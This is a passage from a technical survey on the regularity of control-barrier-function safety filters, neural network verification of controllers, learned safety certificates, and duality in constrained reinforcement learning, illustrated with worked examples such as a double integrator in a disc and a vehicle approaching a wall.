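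In a second example, the action loses its effect as the cart slows down, with x₂' = x₂²u. The safe set and Z are the same, but when the cart moves outward on the boundary near (1, 0), the filter must apply −x₁/x₂². This is about −100 at x₂ = 0.1 and −10,000 at x₂ = 0.01. The filter applies the safe action of smallest magnitude, so any other safe controller must apply at least as large an action. The required action grows without bound as x₂ approaches 0, while a continuous controller is bounded on the disc, so no continuous controller keeps the disc forward invariant.

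These examples illustrate why Alyaseen and colleagues ask whether the filter stays bounded. An unbounded filter proves that no continuous controller satisfies the inequality, while a bounded but discontinuous one leaves the question open. They give a test at each state in Z that needs only derivatives. The filter is unbounded if there is a direction v such that, to first order,

- moving along v does not make h negative;
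- a falls;
- b does not change.

The filter is bounded if no nonzero direction meets these conditions even when a may also stay constant. At (1, 0), the direction v = (0, 1) increases the velocity, and the margin a falls along it at the rate 2 in both examples. In the first, b = −2x₂ changes at the rate −2, so this direction does not meet the conditions, and neither does any other. In the second, b = −2x₂³ does not change to first order, so the filter is unbounded.

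### Conditions for a regular filter

If Z is empty, the filter is locally Lipschitz for a suitable α. An equivalent condition is that ∇h·f > 0 at every boundary state where b = 0. This means the drift must carry the state inward at boundary states where the action has no influence.

When a filter has several constraints, its regularity also depends on how they interact. The table summarizes conditions from Xu, Alyaseen, Konda, Mestres and their colleagues. A constraint is active if the filter's action satisfies it with equality.

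| Constraints | Condition | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| One barrier inequality | b ≠ 0 at every state in D | Locally Lipschitz, but the condition fails on bounded safe sets |
| One barrier inequality | ∇h·f > 0 at every boundary state where b = 0 | Locally Lipschitz on C for a suitable α |
| Several linear ones | A strictly safe action at every state, bounded set of actions | Continuous |
| Several linear ones, action is a single number | A strictly safe action at every state | Locally Lipschitz |
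| Several linear ones | Active constraints linearly independent | Locally Lipschitz |

The rows assume suitably smooth data. Mestres and colleagues also show that the filter is Lipschitz if a strictly safe action exists and every group of active constraints keeps the same number of independent directions nearby.

Alyaseen and colleagues list one more condition, which they take from Konda and colleagues. It requires h to be a strong control barrier function, meaning that some action satisfies the inequality at every state in an open set around C. Konda and colleagues' theorem, however, assumes that some action satisfies it strictly, and continuity can fail without this. Consider the plant

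x' = x(1 − |x|² + x₂(1 + u))

in the plane, again with the unit disc as the safe set and h = 1 − |x|². With α(r) = 2r, some action satisfies the inequality at every state in the plane, so h is a strong control barrier function. On the boundary h changes at the rate −2x₂(1 + u). The filter applies −1 on the upper half of the circle and 0 on the lower half, so it jumps at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The constant action −1 would be safe everywhere.

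Robinson's problem showed that a strictly safe action at every state does not guarantee a Lipschitz filter. Agrawal, Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity*, give a smaller version with only two action components. The filter minimizes u₁² + u₂² subject to

u₁ ≥ 1 and u₁ + x₁u₂ ≥ 1 + x₂.

For small x₁, the two constraints are almost parallel. When x₂ rises from 0 to x₁²/2, the second constraint shifts only slightly, but the optimal action moves along the first constraint and u₂ rises from 0 to x₁/2, so the action changes 1/x₁ times as much as the state. At x₁ = 0.01 this factor is 100, and it grows without bound as x₁ approaches zero.

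In their three-step method, Agrawal and colleagues replace the quadratic program with a second-order cone program, a convex problem whose constraints can limit the length of a vector.

1. Start with a Lipschitz controller π_f that satisfies every constraint.
2. At each state, compute the distance r from π_f(x) to the nearest constraint boundary.
3. Within the ball of radius r around π_f(x), choose the action closest to the desired one.

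Every action in this ball is safe, and the third step has a simple formula, so it needs no numerical solver. If the desired controller, π_f and r have Lipschitz constants L_des, L_f and L_r, the resulting controller has Lipschitz constant at most L_des + 2L_f + L_r. However, the ball may exclude safe actions closer to the desired one.

In one example, the constraints are u₁ ≤ 1 and u₁ + xu₂ ≥ 1 + x, and the desired action is (−2, 0). As x increases through zero, the solution of the quadratic program jumps from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The controller π_f(x) = (1 − x², 1 + 2x) satisfies both constraints at every x, and the method turns it into a Lipschitz filter.

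The method requires π_f, which does not exist where every safe controller must jump. Agrawal and colleagues give two general ways to compute π_f, but both require bounded sets of safe actions and either a strictly safe action at every state or sets that are Lipschitz in the state. Their theorem also requires each constraint, once scaled to unit length, to be Lipschitz in the state. The double integrator in the disc violates this because its scaled constraint reverses direction at x₂ = 0. The method therefore helps with constraints that become parallel, but not with an action that loses its effect on h.

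### Guarantees that assume a safe action exists

All of these results assume that the filter has a safe action available at every state, which is one of the hypotheses that authors often don't check. Kim calls a function a candidate barrier function if its safe set respects the geometric constraints, and a valid one only after someone has shown that, at every state in D, some available action satisfies the inequality. A candidate may not be valid, because real actions are limited.

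In Kim's extreme example, a cart with limited acceleration starts at a wall and moves towards it at the speed of light. The cart still counts as safe under a theorem that assumes a safe controller.

The cart also shows why a purely geometric candidate fails. Let p be the distance from the wall and v the velocity. If h = p, then h changes at the rate v whatever the action, so b = 0 everywhere and the denominator of the filter vanishes at every state. The usual remedy is a high-order barrier function. For a gain k > 0 it uses ψ = v + kp and requires ψ to change at a rate of at least −kψ, which gives

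u ≥ −2kv − k²p.

If the cart approaches at speed s and ψ ≥ 0, then p ≥ s/k, so the required acceleration is at most ks. If acceleration is limited to u_max, a safe action is guaranteed to exist only for approach speeds up to u_max/k. A larger gain k lets the cart come closer before it brakes but requires harder braking.

Kim tested this trade-off in simulation. A robot had to cross a 10-by-10-metre area with ten round obstacles, with 100 random trials per configuration. The table gives the collision rate for the double integrator with a high-order barrier filter and a maximum acceleration of 5 metres per second squared.

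| Gain k | Speed limit 1 m/s | Speed limits 2 to 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 30–33% |
| 4 | 17% | 60–68% |
| 5 | 50% | 74–82% |

At the higher gains, the filter's quadratic program had no solution in up to 8 per cent of trials. The calculation for a flat wall explains the trend but not the exact figures, since the robot had to pass several curved obstacles. Kim warns that a row of zeros does not prove a gain is valid.

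A simpler filter, which only required the predicted position two steps ahead to be collision-free, led to collisions in 87 to 93 per cent of trials. Neither the barrier filter nor a one-step version of this simpler rule led to collisions for a point robot or a robot arm, both modelled with direct control of velocity. These systems are passively safe because they stand still when the action is zero. Kim describes papers that state a theorem for general control-affine plants, use a barrier function based on distance alone, and run experiments only on passively safe robots. These experiments provide little evidence about vehicles with momentum.

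Moving obstacles remove this advantage. In another simulation, Kim trained two policies to steer a velocity-controlled robot through a crowd, one of them with an extra reward for satisfying the barrier inequality. Among 20 moving obstacles, the collision rate over 500 episodes was 19.4 per cent without this reward and 15.6 per cent with it. Adding a barrier filter at run time reduced the rates to 10.8 and 9.8 per cent. According to Kim, collisions remained because several constraints can conflict when actions are limited, and because a filter running in discrete time satisfies the continuous-time inequality only approximately.

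### A safe system without a continuous barrier function

Conversely, a system can be safe even if nobody can find a barrier function for it. Maghenem and Sanfelice, in *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, construct a safe system for which no continuous function of the state is a barrier function. The system has no control input. Its state circles the origin at a constant rate, while its distance r from the origin grows at a rate proportional to r² sin²(1/r). The growth rate is zero at r = 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π) and so on, so infinitely many circular orbits surround the origin. Between neighbouring orbits, the state spirals outward from the smaller towards the larger.

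The safe set is the origin alone, which is forward invariant because a state that starts there never moves. However, no continuous function h can be zero at the origin, negative everywhere else, and nondecreasing along every trajectory. A trajectory that starts just outside one orbit approaches the next larger one, so if h never falls along a trajectory, it is at least as high on the larger orbit as on the smaller one. Since h approaches zero as the orbits shrink toward the origin, it must be at least zero on every orbit.

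The formula is Lipschitz at the origin but not smooth, although Maghenem and Sanfelice describe the system as smooth. Their conclusion still holds, because replacing r² with exp(−1/r) makes the system smooth and the same argument applies.

A barrier function that also depends on time does exist. If a trajectory is at state x at time t, the function's value there is minus that trajectory's distance from the origin at time 0. This function is zero at the origin, negative elsewhere and constant along every trajectory. Maghenem and Sanfelice prove a general version for systems whose trajectories exist for all time and whose set of starting states is closed. If such a system is locally Lipschitz, it is safe exactly when it has a locally Lipschitz barrier function of time and state.

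The counterexample relies on a safe set with no interior. The discs bounded by the orbits are also forward invariant and can be arbitrarily small, but each has a barrier function of the state alone. Konda and colleagues prove that such a function exists for any forward invariant set of a locally Lipschitz system if h is twice continuously differentiable, its gradient is nonzero on the boundary, and the set of states with −δ ≤ h ≤ δ is closed and bounded for every δ. Their inequality allows α to be replaced by some functions that are not increasing.

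### Changing the safe set

One reply to the filter examples is that they depend on an unlucky choice of safe set. For the double integrator this is correct. Replace the disc by the slightly smaller, tilted ellipse

x₁² + 2εx₁x₂ + x₂² ≤ 1 − ε, with 0 < ε < 1.

On the ellipse's boundary, b vanishes only where x₂ = −εx₁. There the cart is moving back towards the centre, and ∇h·f = 2ε(1 − ε²)x₁² > 0. Z is therefore empty and the filter is locally Lipschitz. For ε = 0.1, the ellipse covers about 90 per cent of the disc.

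A smaller ε keeps more of the disc but makes the filter steeper. Near the right-hand end of the ellipse, where x₂ is close to zero, the filter's action changes about 1/ε times as fast as the velocity. At ε = 0.01, the ellipse covers 99 per cent of the disc, but this slope is about 100. As ε tends to zero, this steep change becomes the jump at (1, 0).

Kim recommends repairing the cart-and-wall example in a similar way, by claiming safety only for states from which the cart can still stop in time. With the high-order barrier function, one such set consists of the states with p ≥ 0, v ≥ −kp and an approach speed of at most u_max/k. A cart in this set never needs more braking than is available. States outside the set may also be safe, but the filter doesn't guarantee it.

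Another repair is to require a strictly safe action at every state in C. This makes Z empty, so a filter with a single barrier inequality becomes locally Lipschitz. The repair does not ensure that a robot will get around an obstacle to its goal, and it does not extend to plants that are not control-affine.

No such repair exists for some plants. For the nonholonomic integrator, replacing the unit ball with a smaller set of the same shape does not help, because the Euler characteristic stays the same.

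The cart with x₂' = x₂²u is worse still, because no continuous controller can keep it in a closed and bounded safe set that contains even one state with nonzero velocity. If |u| ≤ U and the cart starts with velocity v > 0, its velocity at time t is at least v/(1 + Uvt). The distance it has covered by then is at least ln(1 + Uvt)/U, which grows without limit, so the cart leaves every bounded set.

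## Neural network verification and learned certificates

A safety filter corrects actions while the system runs, whereas a verifier examines the trained network beforehand. The verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every state in a region, and it returns a proof, a counterexample (a state where the property fails) or no answer. It is sound if it returns a proof only when the property is true. Verifiers must cover infinitely many states with a finite computation, and how they do this determines what they need to assume about the controller.

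### Checking a grid with a Lipschitz margin

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* uses a discrete-time barrier certificate B with the opposite sign from h. B is at most zero at every starting state, is positive at every unsafe state, and satisfies B(x_{k+1}) ≤ λB(x_k) for some λ between 0 and 1. B therefore stays at or below zero, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. Of these three conditions, only the last involves the controller π. The proof that it holds at every state, slightly simplified, goes as follows.

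1. Let g(x) = B(f(x, π(x))) − λB(x). The inequality holds wherever g(x) ≤ 0.
2. Choose a grid such that every state is within a distance η of some grid point.
3. Let L_B, L_f and L_π be Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the plant and the controller. Moving the state by η changes the action by at most L_π η and the next state by at most L_f(1 + L_π)η. It therefore changes g by at most δ = L_B(L_f(1 + L_π) + λ)η.
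4. Check that g ≤ −δ at every grid point. Then g ≤ 0 at every state.

The certificate B, the dynamics f and the controller π must all be Lipschitz. If L_B, L_f and λ are all 1, a controller with L_π = 1 needs a margin of 3η, and one with L_π = 200 needs 202η. To use the same margin as the first, the second controller needs a grid 67 times finer in each direction, which means about 4,500 times as many points for two state variables and 20 million times as many for four.

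The Lipschitz constants used in verification must also be true upper bounds. Multiplying the spectral norms of a network's weight matrices gives an upper bound, but estimating the slope from samples may not. Suppose a controller's action changes from −1 to 1 over 1 cm, and the samples are 10 cm apart. The steepest measured slope is then 20 per metre, while the true Lipschitz constant is at least 200 per metre. A grid check that uses 20 can therefore certify an unsafe controller as safe.

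### What a near-jump costs

With the correct constant, the guarantee is true, but checking it takes a lot of computation. Suppose the check has a margin of 0.1, so that any action within 0.1 of the one computed at a grid point would also pass. With a constant of 200 per metre, every state must be within 0.1/200 metres, or 0.5 mm, of a grid point. A grid spacing of 0.5 mm is fine enough for up to four state variables. The table assumes that each variable has a range of 10 metres.

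| Distance over which the action changes by 2 | Smallest possible Lipschitz constant | Grid spacing | Points, two variables | Points, four variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2 per metre | 5 cm | 4 × 10⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| 10 cm | 20 per metre | 5 mm | 4 × 10⁶ | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| 1 cm | 200 per metre | 0.5 mm | 4 × 10⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |

At a billion checks per second, the last row takes 0.4 seconds for two variables and about five years for four.

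A designer who knows where the controller is steep can use the fine grid only there. If the steep part is a straight strip 1 cm wide, it contains about 4 × 10⁵ grid points for two variables and 1.6 × 10¹⁴ for four. But if the actions in the middle of the strip are unsafe, as they are when every safe controller must jump, a finer grid only locates the failure more precisely.

If a controller really jumps, the grid argument can still work on each side of the jump separately, provided the controller is Lipschitz there.

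### Propagating bounds through a network

Most current verifiers compute bounds on the network's output over a region of inputs. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the standard method, linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis (LiRPA). LiRPA replaces each nonlinear operation with linear lower and upper bounds and combines these bounds layer by layer.

The steep controller from the wall example, which sets the lateral speed to Ly and cuts it off at −1 and 1, is a small ReLU network:

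π(y) = ReLU(Ly + 1) − ReLU(Ly − 1) − 1.

Let L = 5 and −1 ≤ y ≤ 1. A verifier can prove that the speed never exceeds 1 as follows.

1. The inputs to the two ReLUs range from −4 to 6 and from −6 to 4.
2. If a ReLU's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number m, its output lies below the line through (l, 0) and (m, m) and above αz for any α between 0 and 1. This gives ReLU(5y + 1) ≤ 3y + 3 and ReLU(5y − 1) ≥ α(5y − 1).
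3. Together these give π(y) ≤ (3 − 5α)y + 2 + α. With α = 0 the bound is 5 at y = 1. The best choice, α = 0.6, lowers it to 2.6.
4. The bound is still too loose, so the verifier splits the range at y = 0. On the right half, the first ReLU's input is always positive, so its output is exactly 5y + 1, and α = 1 gives π(y) ≤ 1. On the left half, the second ReLU is always zero, and the bound is π(y) ≤ y ≤ 0.

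Branch and bound splits the problem into parts and bounds each one. A verifier can split the input region, or it can split on a single neuron by treating positive and negative inputs to that neuron as separate cases.

The tool α,β-CROWN combines these steps and runs many subproblems in parallel on graphics processors. It placed first among thirteen tools in the field's annual competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

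With L = 500, the same single split still proves that the speed never exceeds 1, whereas a grid would have to be 100 times finer. Larger networks may need many more splits. The method needs valid linear bounds for each operation rather than a Lipschitz constant, and even a discontinuous function can have such bounds. For −1 ≤ y ≤ 1, for example, the sign of y lies between 2y − 1 and 2y + 1.

### Reachable sets of the closed loop

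A bound on the action is not enough to prove where the system will go, so a verifier computes a set that contains every state the closed-loop system can reach.

1. Start with the set of initial states.
2. Bound the controller's actions over this set.
3. Use these bounds and the plant's equation to enclose all possible next states.
4. Check that the enclosure contains no unsafe state, and repeat from step 2 until the time limit.

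For a reach-avoid task, the verifier must also show that every trajectory enters the goal region.

If the verifier bounds the controller and the plant separately, the enclosure can grow quickly. Suppose y lies between −1 and 1, the action is u = −y and the next state is y + 0.5u. The true range of the next state is −0.5 to 0.5. Treating y and u as independent gives −1.5 to 1.5, so the set appears to grow even though it shrinks.

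Akinwande and colleagues' solver, CLIPPER, avoids this by putting all time steps into one computational graph and propagating linear bounds through it. It encloses each nonlinear function in the plant between two surfaces, replaces these with flat bounds, and splits a neuron or the range of a state variable when the bounds are too loose. The theorem that justifies the flat bounds assumes only that the surfaces enclose the function. It requires neither continuity nor a Lipschitz constant, although finding surfaces valid between grid points requires some knowledge of the function.

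CLIPPER checks safety only at discrete time steps. A vehicle that moves 0.5 metres per step can therefore pass through a barrier 0.2 metres thick between two steps without failing the check. Proving safety between steps requires a separate argument.

A verifier can in principle handle a controller that jumps, but it has to split the states at the jump. Suppose the vehicle in the wall example starts between y = −0.2 and y = 0.2 and follows the safe rule of steering fully left if y ≥ 0 and fully right otherwise. A single interval for the action runs from −1 to 1, so the enclosure at the wall runs from −1.7 to 1.7 and contains the whole obstacle. If the verifier splits the starting positions at y = 0, the two enclosures run from 1.5 to 1.7 and from −1.7 to −1.5, and both miss the obstacle.

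Verifiers still need to split when they use nonconvex enclosures. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that the verifier CORA mainly used polynomial zonotopes. These sets can bend around an obstacle, but each is connected because it is the continuous image of a cube. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that CORA was by then using convex zonotopes and splitting both inputs and neurons.

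### Two uses of convexity

In the unsplit calculation, the action interval contained the command to drive straight ahead, which the rule never outputs. Including extra actions in this way can prevent a proof of safety but can't produce a false one, because if the convex hull of the controller's possible actions lies inside the set of safe actions, then so do the possible actions themselves.

Assuming that S is convex has the opposite effect, because it replaces S with its convex hull. R may lie inside that hull but not inside S. In the wall example, steering fully left or fully right is safe at the centre, but driving straight is not. A designer who checks the two extremes and assumes convexity would approve a controller that crashes.

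Sometimes the convexity can be proved. In *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021) train controllers for plants with uncertain parameters, such as an unknown mass. Their safety inequality is affine in the parameters (for mass, in 1/m), so an action that satisfies it at the extreme values also satisfies it for every value in between.

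A convex set of available actions is not enough to make a controller computed by a quadratic program Lipschitz, contrary to what the survey by Dawson and colleagues suggests. For example, the filter for the double integrator in the unit disc is discontinuous, even though its available actions are all the real numbers, which form a convex set.

### Why a necessary jump does not make a sound verifier wrong

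Suppose every safe controller for a task must be discontinuous, and an engineer asks a sound verifier to prove that a continuous network is safe from every start. The claim is false, so the verifier cannot prove it, whether or not the engineer knows about the discontinuity. The verifier can return a counterexample, run out of time, or prove safety for a smaller region that excludes the starts from which the network crashes.

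The verifier can often find a counterexample because the band of starting states that lead to a crash has positive width. As the verifier splits the starting states into smaller boxes, some boxes eventually lie entirely inside the band, and a simulation from any state in them crashes. With a single state variable, only a few boxes near the band remain undecided after each round of splitting.

With more variables, the undecided boxes can cover a whole surface. If each of four variables spans 10 metres, covering a three-dimensional switching surface takes about 10¹² boxes 1 mm wide. A verifier that tries to prove safety right up to the band may therefore run out of time, even if a directed search would find a crash quickly.

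In the competition's scoring, a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and an incorrect result loses 150.

Soundness also depends on arithmetic. Many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network has rounding errors. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it could both count as correct. In 2026 the organizers required a counterexample's inputs to satisfy the input constraints exactly. If its outputs satisfied the output constraints only within 10⁻⁴, the tool still received full points, but the result no longer counted against another tool's proof.

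A steep controller amplifies rounding errors, and these errors may make a switching controller choose a different action. A proof about a switching controller should therefore cover both actions in a narrow zone around the switch.

### Controllers that contain an argmax or a switch

Many controllers score each action on a list and apply the action with the highest score, an operation called argmax. Verifiers can compare the scores, which vary continuously with the state, instead of bounding the argmax as a function.

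In the competition's image classification benchmarks, a tool shows that a small change to an image can't alter its class by proving that no other class can obtain the highest score. Another benchmark, ACAS Xu, comes from an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks score five advisories, including left and right turns. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, so it can switch abruptly from a left turn to a right turn.

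For a controller with m possible actions, the verifier runs one query per action. Each query asks whether the region contains a state where that action is unsafe and scores at least as high as every other action. If the answer to all m queries is no, the controller is safe throughout the region. If two actions tie for the highest score, the queries check both, so the result doesn't depend on how the software breaks ties.

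In the wall example at distance 1.5, one query checks whether the controller chooses left at any y < −0.5, and the other checks whether it chooses right at any y > 0.5. The same approach suits MUPO's mixture policies, which choose between two steering commands by comparing their weights.

With two possible actions, the number of cases can double at each time step, giving up to 1,024 action sequences over ten steps. However, a vehicle that has moved away from the switching line usually stays on the same side.

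Checking a certificate requires a similar comparison, because the barrier inequality uses the same network B at both the current state and the next. The competition's original specification language could not express properties that apply a network more than once. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, removes several such limits and allows specifications with several networks.

### What published certificates cover

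Research on learned certificates rarely tests tasks that force a jump, and when it does, it does not prove safety for all of their states. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) trained controllers together with Lyapunov functions. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) checked very small networks statistically. The table compares these two papers with the work on certificate repair and the combined certificates of Dawson, Qin and colleagues.

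| Work | Systems tested | Region the guarantee is meant to cover | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Pendulum, vehicle following a path, ducted fan, two-link robot | Level set of the Lyapunov function inside a chosen domain | Solver searches the whole domain except a small ball around the target |
| Dawson and colleagues (2021) | Two car models, two quadrotors, a lander, a Segway, a satellite | Level set that separates the safe states from the unsafe ones | Samples and simulation |
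| *Localized Certificate Repair* | Two small nonlinear systems, mountain car, pendulum | Original region plus a box around each new obstacle | Grid with a Lipschitz margin |
| Cao and colleagues | Cart with a pole, quadrotor | Ellipsoid, enlarged for as long as the check succeeds | Random simulations |

Chang and colleagues assume a continuous controller and a Lipschitz closed-loop system. Their method alternates between a learner and a falsifier.

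1. The learner adjusts a controller and a network V to reduce the average of max(0, −V) + max(0, V′) + V(0)² over sampled states, where V′ is the rate of change of V.
2. The falsifier searches the domain for a state where V ≤ 0 or V′ ≥ 0.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and trains again. Otherwise the method stops.

The falsifier, a solver called dReal, may report false counterexamples but never misses a real one. However, Chang and colleagues relaxed the conditions slightly for the ducted fan and the two-link robot to avoid numerical problems.

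None of the four tasks has an obstacle. The wheeled vehicle has to follow a circular path, and its only state variables are the distance and angle errors, so Brockett's obstruction to parking at a point doesn't arise. The method would never certify a ball-shaped region for the nonholonomic integrator, because every such region has a boundary state where no action lowers V.

The pendulum example shows how the choice of state space can hide a jump. Its certificate treats the angle as an ordinary real number and holds wherever the norm of the state is at most 6. The angles 3.2 and −3.08 radians are almost the same physical position, but a linear controller treats them as opposite deviations from upright. The certificate therefore applies to a controller that keeps track of full turns. If the sensor reports only angles between −π and π, the output of the same control formula jumps at the bottom,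 and the proof doesn't cover swings through that point.

Dawson, Qin and colleagues test tasks with obstacles. Their function V is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. It is at most c on the safe set and greater than c on the unsafe set. At every state except the goal, some action must make V fall at a rate of at least λV.

In the satellite task, a spacecraft must approach a target through a 90-degree sector. Positions 4 to 8 units from the target are safe in every direction, but positions within 3 units are unsafe outside the sector. A loop 5 units from the target therefore surrounds the unsafe region. If V satisfied all its conditions, a continuous controller would bring the spacecraft safely to the goal from every point on this loop, but the basin argument shows that this is impossible. The Segway task has the same problem, because the vehicle can duck under its obstacle by leaning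 either forwards or backwards.

Every V trained for these two tasks must therefore violate its conditions somewhere. Dawson, Qin and colleagues found only slight violations, but they measured them as max(dV/dt, 0), which leaves out the λV term. At a saddle of V, where the gradient is zero, this measure is zero even though the condition fails by λV. The measure can therefore miss states where a robot stalls behind an obstacle.

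The controllers nevertheless did well in simulation. The satellite and the Segway stayed safe in all trials, and a quadrotor flying among obstacles reached its goal without a collision in 83 per cent of trials, compared with 53 per cent for the better of two conventional baselines. The paper states that it does not verify V exhaustively and that good simulation results can't replace rigorous verification. An exhaustive verifier would have rejected V for the satellite and the Segway, however long the training lasted.

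Cao and colleagues' guarantee does not require a Lipschitz constant. With confidence at least 1 − δ, the probability that a randomly drawn start and disturbance lead to a failure is at most ε. For ε = δ = 0.01, 459 independent simulations without a failure are enough to establish this. In the wall example with L = 10, the narrowest possible crash band contains 0.025 per cent of the starts between −1 and 1. The controller therefore satisfies the guarantee even if it crashes from every start in the band, and it passes such a test 89 per cent of the time.

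### Repairing a certificate for a new obstacle

*Localized Certificate Repair* (November 2026) deals with new obstacles that appear when a controller already has a certificate. The method draws a box around the obstacle and looks for a new certificate inside it, first by adjusting only the last layer of an existing certificate. If this fails, it also changes the controller inside the box, and as a last resort it retrains both there.

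The combined controller and certificate can therefore both jump at the edge of the box. The paper assumes that policies are Lipschitz, but the proof uses this only within each region. For trajectories that cross the edge, the proof bounds the old certificate on one side and the new one on the other, and checks that the barrier inequality holds across the step, which is a sound way to verify a controller that switches between regions.

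The experiments introduced five obstacles, one after another, in each of four systems. Training a single controller and certificate from scratch succeeded within two hours in only 3 of the 20 cases. Local repair succeeded in all 20 and took less than 90 seconds in 18. The timeouts don't show whether a continuous safe controller was impossible or just hard to find. The success of local repair doesn't show this either, because it demonstrates only that a controller made of several pieces can be safe.

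Inside the box, the controller is still a single Lipschitz network, so a jump at the edge of the box does not let it switch between passing left and right, as some obstacles require. If two trajectories enter through the same side of the box and have to pass the obstacle on opposite sides, some trajectory between them hits it, at least when the time steps are short. Local repair therefore needs either enough room to steer all these trajectories around the same side of the obstacle or a local controller that itself switches.

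The size of the box mattered in the experiments. At 60 per cent of the default margin around the obstacle, repair failed on all four systems, but at the default margin it took less than 15 seconds, not counting the final check at the edges. This fits the wall example, where a controller that always passes on the left needs enough distance to do so. But a small box also leaves the certificate less room to change from negative to positive, and the experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

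## Constrained reinforcement learning and randomized policies

Much of safe reinforcement learning requires only that a policy's average harm stay below a limit, which is weaker than proving safety in every state. A forced jump is a smaller problem for this guarantee, because a narrow band of states that lead to a crash adds little to the average.

### A limit on expected cost

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state s, the policy draws an action a with probability π(a|s), and the next state depends only on s, a and chance. The return J(π) is the expected sum of rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ slightly below 1. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost for each step. The task is then to

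maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_C(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs and d is the limit.

If a crash costs 1 and ends the run, and nothing else has a cost, J_C(π) is the probability of a crash, reduced by discounting. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 150 counts as only 0.22, so a limit of 0.01 on J_C(π) allows up to 4.5 per cent of runs to crash at that step. The examples below leave out discounting.

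The expectation averages over random starting states as well as random actions. A policy can therefore stay within its budget and still take isolated unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

### Averaging actions and mixing occupancy measures

Suppose the vehicle in the wall example starts at the centre, y = 0, at distance 1.5 from the wall. Its network has a single weight θ and always outputs the lateral speed θ. The vehicle reaches the wall at y = 1.5θ, so it is safe if θ ≥ 2/3 or θ ≤ −2/3. The weights 1 and −1 are both safe, but their average, 0, leads to a crash, so the set of safe weights is not convex even for this tiny network.

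The problem becomes linear if one describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that it spends in state s taking action a:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The return is the sum of all rewards weighted by ρ, divided by 1 − γ, and the expected cost has the same form. Both are linear in ρ. The occupancy measures of all randomized policies also form a convex set, so a CMDP with finitely many states and actions is a linear program. From any ρ in this set, one can recover a policy:

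π(a|s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_b ρ(s, b).

Suppose one policy always steers fully left and another always steers fully right, both choosing an action every 0.1 time units. If both start from the centre, they share no other state. The policy recovered from an even mix of their occupancy measures therefore chooses left or right with equal probability at the start. One step later the vehicle is at 0.1 or −0.1, a position that only one of the original policies reaches, and the recovered policy keeps steering in that policy's direction. Its expected cost is the average of the original policies' costs, which are both zero, so it never crashes. Averaging the two actions instead gives a lateral speed of 0 and a certain crash. The results differ because the cost is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the action.

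At states that neither policy visits, the formula gives 0/0 and does not specify an action. A bound derived from an occupancy measure therefore does not cover a vehicle that a gust of wind has pushed into such a state.

### Why the duality gap is zero

Many algorithms replace the limit d with a penalty weighted by λ ≥ 0 and maximize J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d). They raise λ while J_C(π) exceeds d and lower it otherwise. For every λ, the maximum is at least as high as the best return that the limit allows. The lowest of these upper bounds is the dual value, and the difference between it and the best allowed return is the duality gap.

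For example, suppose a short route earns 1 and ends in a crash 2 per cent of the time, a long route earns 0 and is always safe, and the limit on crashes is 1 per cent. The best randomized policy takes the short route half of the time and earns 0.5 on average. For a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, the upper bound on the return is max(0, 1 − 0.02λ) + 0.01λ. This is lowest at λ = 50, where it equals 0.5, so the duality gap is zero. Without randomization, only the long route satisfies the limit, so the best return is 0 and the gap is 0.5.

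Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero whenever rewards and costs are bounded, all randomized policies are available, and Slater's condition holds. Slater's condition requires some policy to satisfy every limit with a margin, as the long route does here.

1. Let P(d) be the best return under the limit d. Take two limits, d₁ and d₂, and a best policy for each.
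2. Mix their occupancy measures with weights μ and 1 − μ. By linearity, the resulting policy has cost at most μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂ and return μP(d₁) + (1 − μ)P(d₂).
3. P is therefore a concave function of the limit. Together with Slater's condition, this makes the gap zero.

The proof does not require the policy to be continuous or the set of safe states to be convex, so the theorem also holds for tasks that only a discontinuous policy can solve. But it does not cover an absolute ban on crashes (d = 0), because no policy can then have a cost below the limit, and Slater's condition fails. With finitely many states and actions, linear programming theory still gives a zero duality gap in this case.

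Even when the duality gap is zero, maximizing the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier can yield a policy that violates the limits. At λ = 50 the two routes are equally good, so always taking the short route also maximizes the Lagrangian, although it crashes twice as often as the limit allows. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a place between them. At the optimal multipliers every state is worth the same, so every policy maximizes the Lagrangian, including one that never visits the first region. The paper's remedy is to keep updating the multipliers while the robot runs and to feed them to the policy as inputs. The robot's long-run averages then satisfy the limits with probability one.

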